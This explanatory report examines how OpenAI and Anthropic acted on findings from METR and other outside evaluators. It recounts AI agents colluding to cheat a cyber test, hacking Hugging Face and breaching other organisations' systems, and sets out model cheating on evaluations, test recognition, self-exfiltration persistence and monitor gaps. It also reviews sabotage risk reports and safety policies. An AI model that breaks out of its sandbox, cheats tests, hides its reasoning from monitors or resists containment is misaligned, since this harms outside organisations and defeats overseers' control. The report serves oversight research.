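In the Hugging Face case, the outside evaluators had no mandate to recommend or check a fix. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its agents had attacked the platform, and on 29 July it agreed with METR and Redwood Research on an investigation. Under the terms given in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators had to answer seven questions, about the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration between agents, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

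The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, how OpenAI could correct it, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether its planned remedies were adequate, and whether the attack was part of a broader pattern.

METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. OpenAI also limited the public report to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The private version had more than 100, and METR paraphrased some of those it could not quote.

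The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They started with about 285 transcripts and ended with about 1,300, many of them millions of tokens long. They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which made up roughly 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have caught them.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They were mainly trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test in which many tasks could not be solved as intended.

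METR and Redwood Research published their analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the independent analysis ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's report to 37. METR had not seen OpenAI's report in advance, and confirming its claims was outside the scope of the analysis.

OpenAI said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible for the incident and delayed its most advanced training runs. The Stack reported in *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* that the pause applied to reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

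In its technical report, OpenAI described stricter isolation of risky tests, tighter limits on internet access, and monitoring of models' reasoning during training and evaluation. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Some of the measures OpenAI listed under "Changes made" were unfinished. For example, it was still developing a tool for halting evaluations across the company and a framework for deciding which kinds of misbehaviour require escalation. A fair score in August was therefore "partly adopted", based on OpenAI's own account.

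The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate key findings and identify improvements, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and a board committee reviewed the remediation. But no outside evaluator published a judgement on whether the measures would work.

OpenAI claimed that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at spotting these behaviours in old transcripts. If its current monitors were improved in the same way, their ability to detect this incident is weak evidence that they would detect a different one.

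The events before the attack show how narrow fixes can fail. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. An alert on 27 June led staff to a test that was still running, but they advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected system, closed the known route into it, and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents were again communicating without permission. OpenAI had quickly fixed a real fault, but the models kept trying to get around the restrictions and soon found another way.

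METR reported in October 2026 that a three-week outside test of OpenAI's internal monitoring had found gaps, and OpenAI has widened its monitoring.

### The incident Anthropic found while preparing for METR

An evaluator can also prompt a developer to find a problem before the evaluation begins. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environments were misconfigured. Anthropic conducted the review with Irregular. By the time of the disclosure, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

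Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it discovered that the search had missed a set of tests that also had internet access. That set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months and was discovered when Anthropic had to gather the evidence for someone else, though Anthropic might eventually have found the gap without METR.

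The longer investigation also changed Anthropic's explanation. In July the company had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they could see was simulated. It later concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them carry on, and that they had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

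Misconfigured tests and reckless models need different remedies. Anthropic addressed the misconfiguration by securing its test environments and setting requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It addressed the recklessness by adding pre-release tests, including a deliberately misconfigured exercise that a model can solve only by going outside its permitted scope.

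In a simulation of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5, the model originally involved, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time. Anthropic could not identify a single cause of the original behaviour and was unsure how well the simulated results would apply to real systems. It found that its new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour, but that the monitors that review transcripts afterwards would have missed the most serious incident.

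These remedies count as partly adopted. Anthropic has changed its tests and safeguards, but the behaviour persists in newer models, according to its own figures. The evidence for the improvement also came from Anthropic, although the company signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents.

That agreement is broader than the one for Hugging Face. It runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR. Under these terms, METR could examine whether the behaviour is part of a wider pattern, a question the Hugging Face agreement excluded.

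### Findings from government institutes

Government institutes also report faults directly to developers. OpenAI says that testing by CAISI and the UK institute led to improvements, which are counted here as adopted based on OpenAI's own account.

The follow-up to a more recent finding took longer. On 4 August 2026 the UK institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. The model's internet access was intentional, unlike in Anthropic's own incidents. Anthropic acknowledged the report on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* and said it was analysing the incident in depth.

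When Anthropic later published its assessment of its own four incidents, it left out the UK incident but said it planned to assess those transcripts too. Strictly, the institute's finding was still unanswered at that point. That description is a little harsh, because Anthropic had publicly acknowledged the problem and its new tests and training concern the same kind of recklessness. But these general improvements do not explain what happened in the institute's test or show that the test would go differently now.

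### Time, cost and outside checks

These cases are few, and in most of them the developer chose to give evaluators access, so they may make developers look more responsive than they usually are. They do suggest why developers fix some problems and not others.

Developers can fix more when they learn of a problem early. Anthropic had time to retrain Claude Opus 4 to resist harmful system prompts. It also found that once the model believed it had begun copying itself out of Anthropic's servers, it would generally continue. But Anthropic added training against this only very late, and the released model still largely behaved this way. The company relied on its security to prevent real escapes, and on evidence that models rarely start such attempts.

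In the gpt-oss review, OpenAI implemented five of METR's seven recommendations on elicitation but only two of six on additional evaluations. The most likely reason is that additional evaluations take more work. Some of the five elicitation changes needed only a clearer explanation or an extra graph, whereas experts need time to write new biology tests, and more experts have to take them to provide a baseline.

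But money does not explain OpenAI's refusal to share its thresholds, which it says it had already written down. Publishing them would cost almost nothing now, but if a model later exceeded them, OpenAI could be forced to add expensive safeguards or delay a release. The two-week training pause after the Hugging Face attack was presumably far more expensive than anything METR had asked for in the gpt-oss review. OpenAI accepted that cost after its agents had broken into another company, when doing nothing would have been hard to defend.

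Outside checks seem to help, although developers that invite them may also be more willing to fix problems. METR got a fuller answer about thresholds because it read the published paper and asked again. Anthropic found its fourth incident because METR was about to look at the transcripts. By contrast, when Anthropic released the final Claude Opus 4, nobody outside the company had repeated Apollo's tests on it.

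Developers and evaluators could agree before testing starts that the evaluator will rerun any test that led to a serious finding, using the version the developer intends to release. This would give the developer better evidence that its fix had worked, while letting the evaluator keep its questions secret. Scheduling would be difficult, since METR usually needs at least a week or two to measure a model's time horizon. A developer that finishes a fix three days before launch would have to delay the release or go ahead with a fix that no one else has tested.

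## What happens when a reviewer disputes a developer's own risk report

A reviewer of a risk report assesses the developer's evidence and reasoning and states whether it agrees. The reviewer may not run any new tests, so its criticism mostly leads to changes in the report, whereas an evaluator that tests a model may prompt the developer to retrain it.

METR reviewed four Anthropic reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In the first three cases, it split Anthropic's case into separate claims. It graded each claim for analytical rigor, meaning whether the reasoning supports the claim, and for adequacy of information, meaning whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly or left gaps it could easily have filled. METR then stated how far it agreed with the claim. It used these grades:

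| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Sufficient | No issues, or only minor ones that are unlikely to affect the report's key conclusion |
| Significant issue | At least one issue that creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not affect the key conclusion |
| Critical issue | At least one issue so severe that METR significantly disagrees with the key conclusion |

METR called the middle grade "non-critical" in 2025. It gave no critical grades in these reviews, partly because, under its definitions, a developer's bad argument for a conclusion that METR believes for other reasons can get no grade worse than "significant issue".

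### The pilot report on sabotage

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company's first report of this kind, as practice for obligations that its safety framework might later impose. They considered nine ways in which Claude Opus 4 might act on its own to help cause a later catastrophe, such as planting back doors in code or poisoning the training data of future models. They argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

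METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's main concern was that hiding a bad motive might not be a complex task. A model could learn in training never to write such a motive down, and Anthropic's tests might then miss it. METR still thought this unlikely, given the model's limited abilities.

METR's questions also led Anthropic to correct its account of the training. METR had sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or cheating in its reasoning. Such penalties can teach a model to stop mentioning a plan while still following it. Anthropic first answered that pressure from such penalties had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible,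 and revised parts of its report. This is the best evidence that a review can improve a report's substance as well as its wording.

METR tried to check Anthropic's other answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's answers, which is only slightly reassuring.

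Anthropic also asked METR to comment on its redactions. METR found that they were small, clearly marked, and justified by the need to prevent misuse or protect commercial secrets. It recommended that Anthropic summarise the redacted evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic then told readers that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", a measure of training computation that accounts for better methods. METR could not verify that estimate directly.

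METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report from 20 August to 28 October 2025. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version lists three significant and nine minor ones, some of them new. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems between the two versions. Readers therefore see METR's opinion of an improved report but not most of its original objections.

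Anthropic checked the review before publication under a non-disclosure agreement and changed nothing. METR had informally understood that the check was only for confidential information.

### Two reviews of the Claude Opus 4.6 report

METR wrote two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, which make Anthropic's revisions easier to follow. METR sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks after receiving the February version, and Anthropic responded with a revised version dated 3 March. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the review of the February version, because it covers the report as METR first received it.

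METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March text, reports that Anthropic's revisions resolved two significant issues, six minor ones and one that Anthropic had already answered privately. For example, METR had asked Anthropic to state more clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally in a testable form.

METR maintained its main objection, which was to Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR recorded its own view as "uncertain". The model might recognise artificial scenarios and behave well in them, and Anthropic had not investigated in depth how much this affected the results. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed. While measuring time horizons, METR had found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared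 with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It was more confident of this because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

Anthropic also told METR privately about problems with one of its experiments, a test of whether the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. The disclosure made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained mistakes nobody had caught.

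Anthropic had removed five passages from the public report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought that publishing them would not have helped the public understand the risk much better, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. Anthropic could veto METR's review, but METR only reworded its description of one minor issue, to reveal less about how Anthropic's training had changed since Opus 4.5.

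### The survey of 16 employees

METR was more critical of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and concluded that the risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field was very low. The model already scored near the maximum on most of the relevant automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

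METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the most important question employees had to answer: whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance that the model met the threshold, they would all have chosen the lowest answer. Anthropic could then have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold, even though a 40% chance would hardly be reassuring. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting employees give any percentage.

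The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Anthropic told employees in the introduction that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and it put the key question in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that employees could accurately judge AI's effect on their work, because its own experiments had shown that software developers found this hard.

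Five of the 16 employees did not choose the lowest answer at first. Three thought it likely that the model could become such a replacement, and two thought this was already possible. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they either had a different or easier threshold in mind or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It then wrote in the risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

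But Anthropic told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different", and had counted the missing response as negative. The accurate result was 15 negative answers and one missing answer. The difference is small, but METR rated it a significant issue. Anthropic had also followed up only with employees whose answers implied higher risk, which could have pressured them to change their minds. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received.

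METR also objected more broadly to Anthropic's focus on whether AI could fully automate research. Even before then, if AI systems did all the programming, experiments and analysis while humans still chose the overall direction, research could speed up dramatically and bring many of the same risks.

METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the report (METR, 2026). It agreed because of its own testing, and because nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating research in an important field. Without such outside evidence, METR would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information, and given some critical grades if the answers were not good enough.

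METR began the review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and submitted two final versions on 27 April. METR published them on 8 May, nine weeks after starting the review. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

Anthropic again held a veto, but it made no redactions and let METR publish its judgement that the evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had more reason to use its veto than in the earlier reviews, though probably less than if METR had also disagreed with the conclusion.

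METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and to add the word "modest" when describing the improvements to tools, since leaving it out slightly overstated the survey's result. METR therefore dropped both issues from its updated review and raised the grade for adequacy of information to "sufficient", although Anthropic had not yet published the corrected text. On 13 May, METR's website still described the changes as expected, and neither organisation appears to have publicly confirmed that Anthropic made them.

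### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered models up to 15 July. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). METR reviewed the report's sections on that risk and on automated research.

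Its reviewers described the review of the misalignment section, published on 20 October, as "relatively lightweight". Jurkovic and colleagues saw only the internal report and made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summed up their review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low.

METR's review of the automated research section followed on 5 November, together with its acceleration assessment. METR had much more evidence for this review. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought these models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold and that Anthropic had understated the acceleration. *AI hallucinating misleading information* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's definition of the relevant speed-up as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted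 rates of progress".

Anthropic was more confident in public than in private that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public report that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed 2.

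METR calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that research progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A year's worth of progress at the old rate takes about 185 days at a factor of 1.97 and about 183 days at a factor of 2, a difference too small for anyone to measure. A reader who learned only that the factor was below 2 would therefore have got a misleading impression of how close Anthropic was to its threshold.

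METR could point this out because it had seen both versions. A reviewer with only the public report could have asked how far below 2 the estimate was, but would have had to rely on Anthropic's answer.

### The threshold announcement

Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its S-1 that it had met the threshold. An S-1 is the registration statement that a US company files before selling shares to the public. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) dates the amendment to 10 November. Either an observed or an expected speed-up can meet Anthropic's threshold. The company wrote that it had based its decision on future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

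Anthropic was already examining the question, although the timing makes it look as though METR forced it to concede. ETV Bharat reported that when METR published its findings, McCandlish promised an analysis within weeks of where Anthropic stood against its safety framework. He also said that Anthropic had started the project with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

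Anthropic had other reasons to revise its position. It released two new models on 9 November, so it had more recent evidence than METR's review of the July models. It was also preparing a share sale. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic first published its filing for the sale on 26 October and amended it on 2 November. According to the article, changes between versions of such filings may reflect the regulator's comments, new business developments or management decisions.

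The five-day gap, however, understates how long Anthropic had to consider METR's findings. Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying it submitted a report of about 100 pages, which Anthropic then redacted, so the company knew METR's conclusions before the public did. METR may well have influenced the decision, and its public findings probably made it harder for Anthropic to keep saying the threshold had not been met. But there is no direct evidence that Anthropic would have decided differently without METR.

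Anthropic's announcement also left the original dispute unresolved. METR had questioned whether the July models had already crossed the threshold, but Anthropic based its November decision on models it expected to build, so it could declare the threshold met without admitting that its August report had been wrong. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the review, writing that, based on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

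### What changed after the reviews

METR agreed every time that the risk of catastrophe was low or very low. Its disputes with Anthropic were about evidence, reasoning and, in November, the threshold. The terms of the reviews changed more than METR's overall verdict did:

| Review | METR's verdict | Anthropic's rights | What changed before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Agreed; some reasoning overconfident | Review before publication | Nothing at Anthropic's request |
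| Opus 4.6 sabotage, March 2026 | Agreed; several claims weakly supported | Veto and redaction | METR reworded one minor issue |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Agreed; evidence inadequate | Veto and redaction | No redactions |
| Misalignment, 20 October 2026 | Agreed; methodology questioned | Veto and redaction | Minor changes after feedback |
| Automated research, 5 November 2026 | Agreed; threshold plausibly crossed | Redaction of non-public information | METR described the redactions that mattered to its conclusions |

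The reviews most directly affected what Anthropic wrote and the evidence behind it. Anthropic revised its account of training pressure in 2025 because METR asked about it, and its revised Opus 4.6 report resolved eight of the issues METR had raised.

Some of Anthropic's later changes match METR's advice but may have had other causes. In March, METR had objected that Opus 4.6 might recognise tests. Anthropic's August report listed as a limitation that models might do this more often than the company believed. The report also included a section on how well Anthropic's automated monitoring worked. METR had recommended such checks in its pilot review.

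METR's disputes do not seem to have changed any risk rating. METR had agreed with the "very low" ratings in March and May, so Anthropic went further than METR had asked when it raised its misalignment rating in August.

The reviews' effect on safeguards is the hardest to judge. In March METR advised Anthropic to expand its monitoring of Claude Code, the coding tool its staff use, from 10% of activity to nearly all. There appears to be no public list of adopted recommendations for Anthropic's risk reports, as there is for gpt-oss, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic followed this advice, rejected it or had already planned the change.

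### When the developer chooses the evidence

A reviewer can easily find a weak step in a developer's argument but will struggle to find a fact the developer has left out. The staff survey shows how such an omission can mislead a reviewer. In its March review, METR criticised how Anthropic had followed up with the five employees, but wrote that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. METR was already suspicious of the survey, but it learned of the mistake only when Anthropic told it about the missing answer, and it corrected the error in its next review.

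A developer may also not know about a problem. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges with the models. Anthropic disclosed this gap in its August report, but the gap was still open in February, when Anthropic published its previous risk report. An outsider reviewing the written argument for these safeguards would probably have missed the gap unless someone at Anthropic had mentioned it. METR did not review the sections on biological weapons.

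Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the August report because Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed alarming information. But his approval depended on the assumption that the company was not silently omitting the worst of it. A reviewer who sees only documents chosen by the developer cannot test that assumption.

Reviewers can reduce the problem by choosing some of the evidence themselves. They could pick employees to interview, request a random sample of incident records, or ask for the raw survey responses instead of a summary. Anthropic gave METR much more data for the November review than for October's, though Anthropic could still decline individual requests. METR's objection in November was also more specific. The two reviews covered different subjects, but the comparison suggests that better access helps a reviewer find problems in the evidence as well as in the reasoning.

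Public use of a model is another check on what the developer provides. In March and May 2026, METR was reassured that Opus 4.6 had been publicly available for weeks or months without a catastrophe or a credible report of automated research. There is no such evidence for a model that stays inside the company. Anthropic's August report covered one such model, which it called Model 2 and had no plans to release. Brinsa notes that METR neither requested nor received access to try Anthropic's unreleased models during its assessment that autumn.

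## Company policies, industry standards and voluntary accords on acting on findings

Anthropic invited METR to review its risk reports largely by choice, since its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* leave those companies more discretion. In autumn 2026, developers also promised outside scrutiny by signing two voluntary accords, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

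These documents differ on when a developer must let outsiders in, but none of them appears to oblige it to fix what they find:

| | Must an outside evaluation take place? | Must someone publish the findings? | Must the developer respond or fix? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy (July 2026) | Yes, if a risk report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks | Anthropic asks the reviewer for a public report, but a review for the Trust may be private | No | Anthropic's executives, board and Trust |
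| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | When OpenAI thinks it necessary | OpenAI decides what to report | No, but a higher capability rating requires stronger safeguards | OpenAI's leadership |
| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) | At Google's discretion | Google writes its own summary | No | Google's internal councils |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Yes; companies must hire auditors by 31 December | No known duty | No known duty | Voluntary, with no known penalty |
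| Paris Call (November 2026) | "Where appropriate" | No known duty, but signatories share alerts about serious incidents | No known duty | Voluntary, with no known penalty |

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026. In it, Anthropic promises to "work toward a practice of seeking comprehensive, public external review" of its risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months.

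Outside review is compulsory when a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has significantly redacted the public version. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Redactions are significant if someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agreed with Anthropic's conclusions. The chief executive, the board, the Trust and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, can apparently each make that judgement. At least 200 employees also see the unredacted report and can object if they think the public version leaves out too much.

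*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes the capability condition as a very high bar. The condition is met if, for example, Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate and automation is a plausible cause. This is more demanding than it sounds because progress compounds. Suppose a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. At twice the rate, one year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one.

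Anthropic announced in November that it had met this threshold, so its next heavily redacted report should get a compulsory review. But under version 3.4, the duty applies to reports that cover a highly capable model, and Anthropic based its November decision on models it expected to build. It could therefore argue that no review is required because no model in the report has crossed the threshold. That argument would be awkward to defend in public, but the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy.

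The Long-Term Benefit Trust can avoid this problem by itself requesting a review of all or part of a risk report, regardless of how capable the models are or how little Anthropic has redacted. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and appoint some of its directors. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the Trust gained the power to request reviews and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers on 29 April 2026.

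This is the policy's strongest check on management, but the review can be public or private, and the policy does not specify who decides. A reviewer could tell the Trust that a report was badly wrong without the public learning that the review had taken place.

In a full review, the reviewer gets a version of the report with almost no redactions, assesses its evidence, its reasoning and the redactions in the public version, and recommends ways to reduce risk. The reviewer must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what it likes, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review. METR did not have this freedom in October, when Anthropic could still veto its review of the August report, presumably because that review fell outside the compulsory process.

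Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days. This is a tight schedule, since METR took 52 days to submit its final reviews of just one section of the February report, the one on automated research.

Reviewers' comments may also arrive too late to affect the decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report before they send it to the board and the Trust, and outside reviewers receive it within a week of that. The two executives consider any outside feedback they already have and make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on plans for development and deployment. Anthropic hopes to complete outside reviews before the board and the Trust do theirs, and may require this later.

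No clause obliges Anthropic to answer a reviewer's recommendations. A recommendation becomes more binding if Anthropic adopts it and describes the new safeguard in a risk report, because the company promises to follow such descriptions or report noteworthy departures. For example, if METR advises more monitoring and Anthropic writes that it now monitors nearly all activity, it should disclose any later reduction in its next report. The promise does not require Anthropic to report advice it ignores.

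About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outsider to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it could show that a reviewer received the right document on time, but not whether Anthropic was wrong to reject the reviewer's advice. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the result.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish each new version, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect. It amended the policy four times between April and July 2026. One amendment gave the Trust its new powers, and two changed or clarified the threshold that helps determine when outside review is required.

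In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz called version 3.0 a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic could change it at any time. The Trust's new powers weaken this criticism somewhat, but the board can still remove those powers because it only has to consult the Trust.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards are good enough and recommends what to do, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, while one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

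An outside finding can therefore have large consequences if OpenAI accepts it. For example, if an evaluator shows that a model OpenAI had rated below High can give novices serious help with a biological weapon, and OpenAI's leadership agrees, the company must strengthen its safeguards before release. The framework gives the evaluator no way to appeal if the leadership disagrees.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first Critical rating, for a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had earlier promised to test Astra's capabilities with "relevant government agencies and select AI safety organizations". OpenAI chose those organisations and set the rating itself.

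When OpenAI published the framework, it also reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to acknowledge the change publicly. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version. Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the April 2025 framework to rate Astra.

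The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how OpenAI meets its legal obligations. OpenAI (2026) describes a separate document, the *Preparedness Framework*, as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

Google DeepMind's framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Internal councils review the company's response when a model approaches one of these levels. Google decides whether to involve outside testers, and it told the Future of Life Institute that it has the final say on the summary of their work. Google can also revise the framework, and did so twice between May 2024 and September 2025.

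### The accords

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised to publish safety frameworks and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". They also promised to explain how, if at all, they involved outsiders in assessing risks, so a company that had involved none could keep that promise by saying so.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is firmer about requiring an outside check. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which the auditors should apply, are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline.

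The deadlines do not specify who will receive an auditor's findings, whether the public will see them, or what a company must do if its controls are poor. The January standards could specify these things, but a standard for controls might cover only what the company does, not what the auditor reports.

An audit of controls also differs from an evaluation of a model. OpenAI expects its staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they cannot dismiss the alert within 30 minutes, and an auditor could check old alerts to see whether they did. That would be valuable, but it would not show how often the model tries to escape or whether the monitors detect the attempts.

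ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its November agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire support its commitments under the accord, which include "independent assessments of our safety controls". Mowshowitz finds this plausible but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An auditor of controls would normally check this first, so these agreements may not be enough to meet the December deadline.

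Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call on 9 November. Google and Meta did not. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. "Where appropriate" leaves developers as much discretion as the Seoul commitments did. The alerts could be more useful for follow-up, because a developer that learns how another company's agents escaped can check its own systems for the same weakness.

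### Proposed standards for evaluations

Several proposals would make evaluations more rigorous, but they cover how evaluators should test and report more fully than how developers should respond. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that a report identify the claim tested, the exact system, the tools and software around the model, the budget, and the checks for misleading results.

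The token budget can greatly affect a finding. In cyberattack tests by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe such a score as a lower bound. It also suggests reporting the cost of each success. If an attack works in 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $50, a success costs $2,500 on average, which many criminals could afford.

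Checks for cheating matter as much. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR stopped counting successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test. Apollo Research had a different problem with GPT-5.5. The model did not deliberately underperform when high scores might have led to restrictions on it, but in 52% of the samples from this test, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test.

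The playbook has no terms on who may publish a report, whether the developer must respond, or whether anyone should repeat the test after a fix. Its reporting rules would still help with follow-up, because readers comparing results from before and after a fix need to know that the evaluator tried equally hard both times.

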